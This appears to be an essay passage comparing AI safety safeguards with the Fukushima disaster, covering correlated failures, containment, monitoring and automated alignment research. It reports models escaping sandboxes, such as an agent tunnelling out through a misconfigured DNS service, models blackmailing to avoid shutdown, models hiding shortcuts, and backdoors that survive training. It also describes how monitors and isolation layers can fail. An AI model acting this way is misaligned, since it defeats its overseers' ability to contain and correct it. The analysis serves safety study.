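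But TEPCO also reassessed its tsunami hazard, and when trial calculations in 2008 gave alarming results, it waited for a review of the method instead of adding protection. Frequent testing is therefore of little use unless a worrying result quickly leads to a change in protection.

OpenAI responded faster in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes the company's decision to strengthen its safeguards to its models' break-out in July and to preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company had paused some training of its newest model for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI did not conclude that Astra met the threshold until 1 September.

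OpenAI took precautions while the evidence was still incomplete, as the IAEA thought TEPCO should have done. However, OpenAI had just seen its models break into another company's systems, whereas TEPCO had only a calculation, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI would have paused on the preliminary evidence alone.

Anthropic made a different choice. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report to argue that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. The argument may have been right, but it relied on the company's tests, and Mythos 5 had already passed an audit that missed a serious weakness.

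### Small failures as warnings

According to Transformer, Garriga-Alonso thinks alignment has proved less difficult than people feared because researchers can make repeated mistakes without disaster and learn from each one. New models are very expensive, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far been only somewhat better than their predecessors. Garriga-Alonso therefore thinks no single model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Researchers can also deliberately cause small failures by making real models misbehave in controlled settings, where they can test possible remedies.

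In July 2026 OpenAI described a case in which this approach helped. After several incidents, the company paused its staff's use of a new model built for long tasks. It turned the failures into new tests and began to monitor whole sequences of actions, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to harm. OpenAI found that a model that did better on the new tests also behaved more safely in real use.

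Even if AI ability rises smoothly, small failures may not come first, because there may be a cliff edge like the one at Fukushima Daiichi's 10 m ground level. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, told Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects trouble as AI systems become more powerful than people, because they will then have many more ways to act, including ways to hide what they do.

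Leike partly agrees and describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" because people can still understand what models produce. Failures at this stage may reveal little about models whose output people can't understand.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make a related objection in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. In physics, a mistaken theory usually fails a later experiment, and physicists correct it. An overconfident safety assessment of a very capable AI system could lead a developer to release the system before anyone found the mistake, and the harm might then be impossible to undo.

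The warning argument therefore works best for failures that people can see and survive, such as the incidents of 2026. It also holds only if developers draw a broad enough lesson from each failure. After the 1991 leak, TEPCO guarded only against further indoor leaks, and a developer that trains a model only on the exact failures it has seen could make the same mistake.

### Layers that fail together only some of the time

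Safeguards don't have to be fully independent to be useful. Real safeguards probably fall between Dung and Mai's extremes of complete independence and perfect correlation.

Suppose that two layers each fail in a fraction q of situations, and that ρ is the correlation between their failures. A correlation of 0 means that one layer's failure gives no information about the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always fail together. The chance that both fail is:

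P₂ = q² + ρq(1 − q)

If two layers each fail 10 per cent of the time and the correlation between their failures is 0.2, both fail together 2.8 per cent of the time (0.01 + 0.018). That is almost three times the 1 per cent expected from independent layers, but still much lower than the 10 per cent for one layer alone.

With more layers, the answer also depends on how the failures cluster. One standard choice, the beta-binomial model, assumes that some situations are harder than others. Within any one situation, the layers fail independently and with the same probability, but that probability varies between situations around an average of q. The chance that all n layers fail is then a product of n terms, with k running from 0 to n − 1:

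Pₙ = ∏ [q(1 − ρ) + kρ] / [1 − ρ + kρ]

The table uses a failure rate of 10 per cent for each layer. Both this rate and the correlations are invented.

| Correlation | Two layers | Four layers | Ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.00000001% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.16% | 0.0017% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 0.54% | 0.039% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The optimists are right that imperfect layers help. At a correlation of 0.2, four layers reduce the failure rate from 10 per cent to about half of one per cent. But a developer who assumed the layers were independent would estimate 0.01 per cent, understating the rate by a factor of 54. At a correlation of 0.5, ten layers fail slightly more often than two independent ones, so making a few layers less alike can be better than adding more of the same kind.

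A failure rate of half a per cent may also be too high for systems that act on a large scale. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If each agent tried one thing that the safeguards should stop, four layers with a correlation of 0.2 would all fail together about 54 times.

Nobody has measured these correlations across a developer's full set of safeguards. A figure measured on today's models might also be wrong for the next ones. Bowkis and colleagues warn that correlations can change suddenly when a model gains an ability, if several safety results depended on the model lacking it.

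### A hazard that can respond to its defences

The table's averages are too reassuring because they hold only if hard situations arise by chance. A capable AI model, or a person using one to do harm, can try many routes and keep looking for one of the rare situations in which every layer of safeguards is weak. A tsunami can't search for weaknesses, so in this respect the comparison with Fukushima understates the difficulty of protecting against AI.

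AI developers, however, can reduce the hazard itself through training, which engineers cannot do with a tsunami. Leike reports that Anthropic's models became much better aligned between May and November 2025, according to automated audits in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the result. Simple additions to the training data reduced agentic misalignment, such as a model blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down, to almost zero. Anthropic also removed a set of training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests, and the model became both less aware of tests and less misaligned.

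Training can reduce the hazard itself as well as strengthen the defences. More capable models can also help the defenders. OpenAI has used models to find flaws in other models' answers, and it looks for safety methods that improve as models do.

But training doesn't always remove the behaviour it targets. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. Human feedback, training on honest and harmless answers, and training on deliberately difficult cases did not remove the backdoor, even when combined. Training can also teach a model to conceal a problem, as Google's accidental penalty taught a model to hide shortcuts. And Leike's main evidence comes from automated audits, the kind of test that later failed to reveal Mythos 5's weakness.

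Developers have real control over their models' behaviour, which TEPCO never had over the sea. They have less control over whether their tests give accurate results, so their ability to train models is a better reason for optimism about easily observed failures than about deception.

### Containment that depends less on predicting ability

A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by assuming that a model may be more capable, or worse behaved, than its tests suggest. OpenAI moved toward this approach after the July break-out. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported the main change in October, and OpenAI described the full system on 18 November. According to 日本時事新聞, the company concluded that alignment alone could not yet prevent harm during research, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring then.

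| Measure | Why it relies less on a forecast | What it still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| No live internet during frontier training | Even a skilled hacker can't attack outsiders without a connection | A boundary with no gaps |
| Three boundaries: restricted permissions, a virtual machine (software that imitates a separate computer) and a closed network | A model that escapes from one still faces the others | No flaw that opens all three |
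| Constant attacks on the boundaries by teams of OpenAI's strongest models | The test gets harder as models improve | Attackers as capable as the model in training |
| Monitoring of everything frontier models produce | It can detect an escape by an unexpected route | Monitors that recognise what they see |
| A central system that can halt research jobs | It doesn't matter why the model has to stop | A quick decision to use it |

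OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a halt system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the machines that run the models, so researchers don't have to build a stop function into each program. If the Control Room fails, the models' output also stops.

Stopping a model is in one way easier than stopping a reactor, which still needs cooling after shutdown. A halted model does nothing more, but halting it can't undo what it has already done or stop software it has left running on someone else's computer.

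An incident on 20 September shows the value and the limits of these layers. An agent working on a training task found a misconfigured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job did not stop for two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers.

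One flaw had opened the network, but the monitor worked in a different way and caught the escape, which is good evidence for diverse layers. The slow response would have mattered much more if the agent had been attacking someone. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. But for other kinds of misbehaviour, the 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to act.

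These measures are also much stricter in research than in use. Once OpenAI's staff start using a model for work, it can reach the internet and the company's messages, source code and some of its computer systems. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk and then relies more on the model's training, automated filters and monitoring. A model that never escapes in research may therefore be tested hardest later, after the strongest barriers have been removed.

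### AI agents that repair known failures

The optimists also hope that AI will do much of the safety work. Leike argues that people only have to build an AI researcher about as good as themselves, check that they can trust it, and let it work on the harder problem of aligning a superhuman system.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested part of this plan at Anthropic. They chose ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The agents worked in a loop:

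1. Read earlier research and the other agents' results.
2. Propose a training method and write a short paper about it.
3. Submit the code to an AI monitor, which checks for cheating.
4. Train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. Receive a score on three to five tests, then try again, for up to 48 hours.

The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on the tests, so a method that made no progress on any one test scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

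The leading method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours on ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

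The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

A second experiment was closer to Leike's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent in an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full training. This suggests that a model can help to align a slightly more capable successor, but gives little evidence about whether it could help to align a much more capable one.

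The study's main limit is that the agents need a test to improve on, so they can't work on a failure that is new or too rare to have one. TEPCO's tsunami simulations had a similar limit, since they covered only the earthquakes on the JSCE list. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

The agents also tended to use the same basic technique, which appeared in 98 per cent of the methods for sycophancy and 95 per cent of those for power seeking. A fault in that technique could affect nearly every proposed repair. The monitors that looked for cheating also ran on Opus 4.8, so they might have shared the agents' blind spots. They found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, and none of the flagged attempts produced a reported method.

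Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, expect such correlations to become more dangerous as AI takes over more of the research. They imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe. Together they look convincing, but if all ten depend on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they are much weaker evidence than they seem. Leike suggests asking models to repeat important experiments many times. This would expose lucky results, but not an error that the same model makes every time.

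### Observations that would favour each side

The most useful evidence would come from testing all of a developer's safeguards on the same attacks and recording which safeguards fail together. If their failures were only weakly correlated, and stayed that way as models became more capable, the optimists would have good reason to rely on layers. If the correlation rose with each new model, that would support the comparison with Fukushima, even if every safeguard became more reliable on its own.

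The optimists also expect new kinds of misbehaviour to show up first in tests or minor incidents, and developers to fix them before they cause serious harm. A single new ability that let a model leave its sandbox, deceive its monitors and ignore its safety training at the same time would be strong evidence against that view. So would a company's decision to keep its old safeguards while it debated a test that had shown signs of a dangerous ability.

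Automated research would be a much stronger reason for optimism if agents found and fixed serious failures that nobody had given them a test for. Researchers could try this by hiding a flaw in a model and giving the agents no hint of what it was.

Several years without a disaster would be weaker evidence than any of these observations, because Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi had been running for almost forty years when the tsunami hit.
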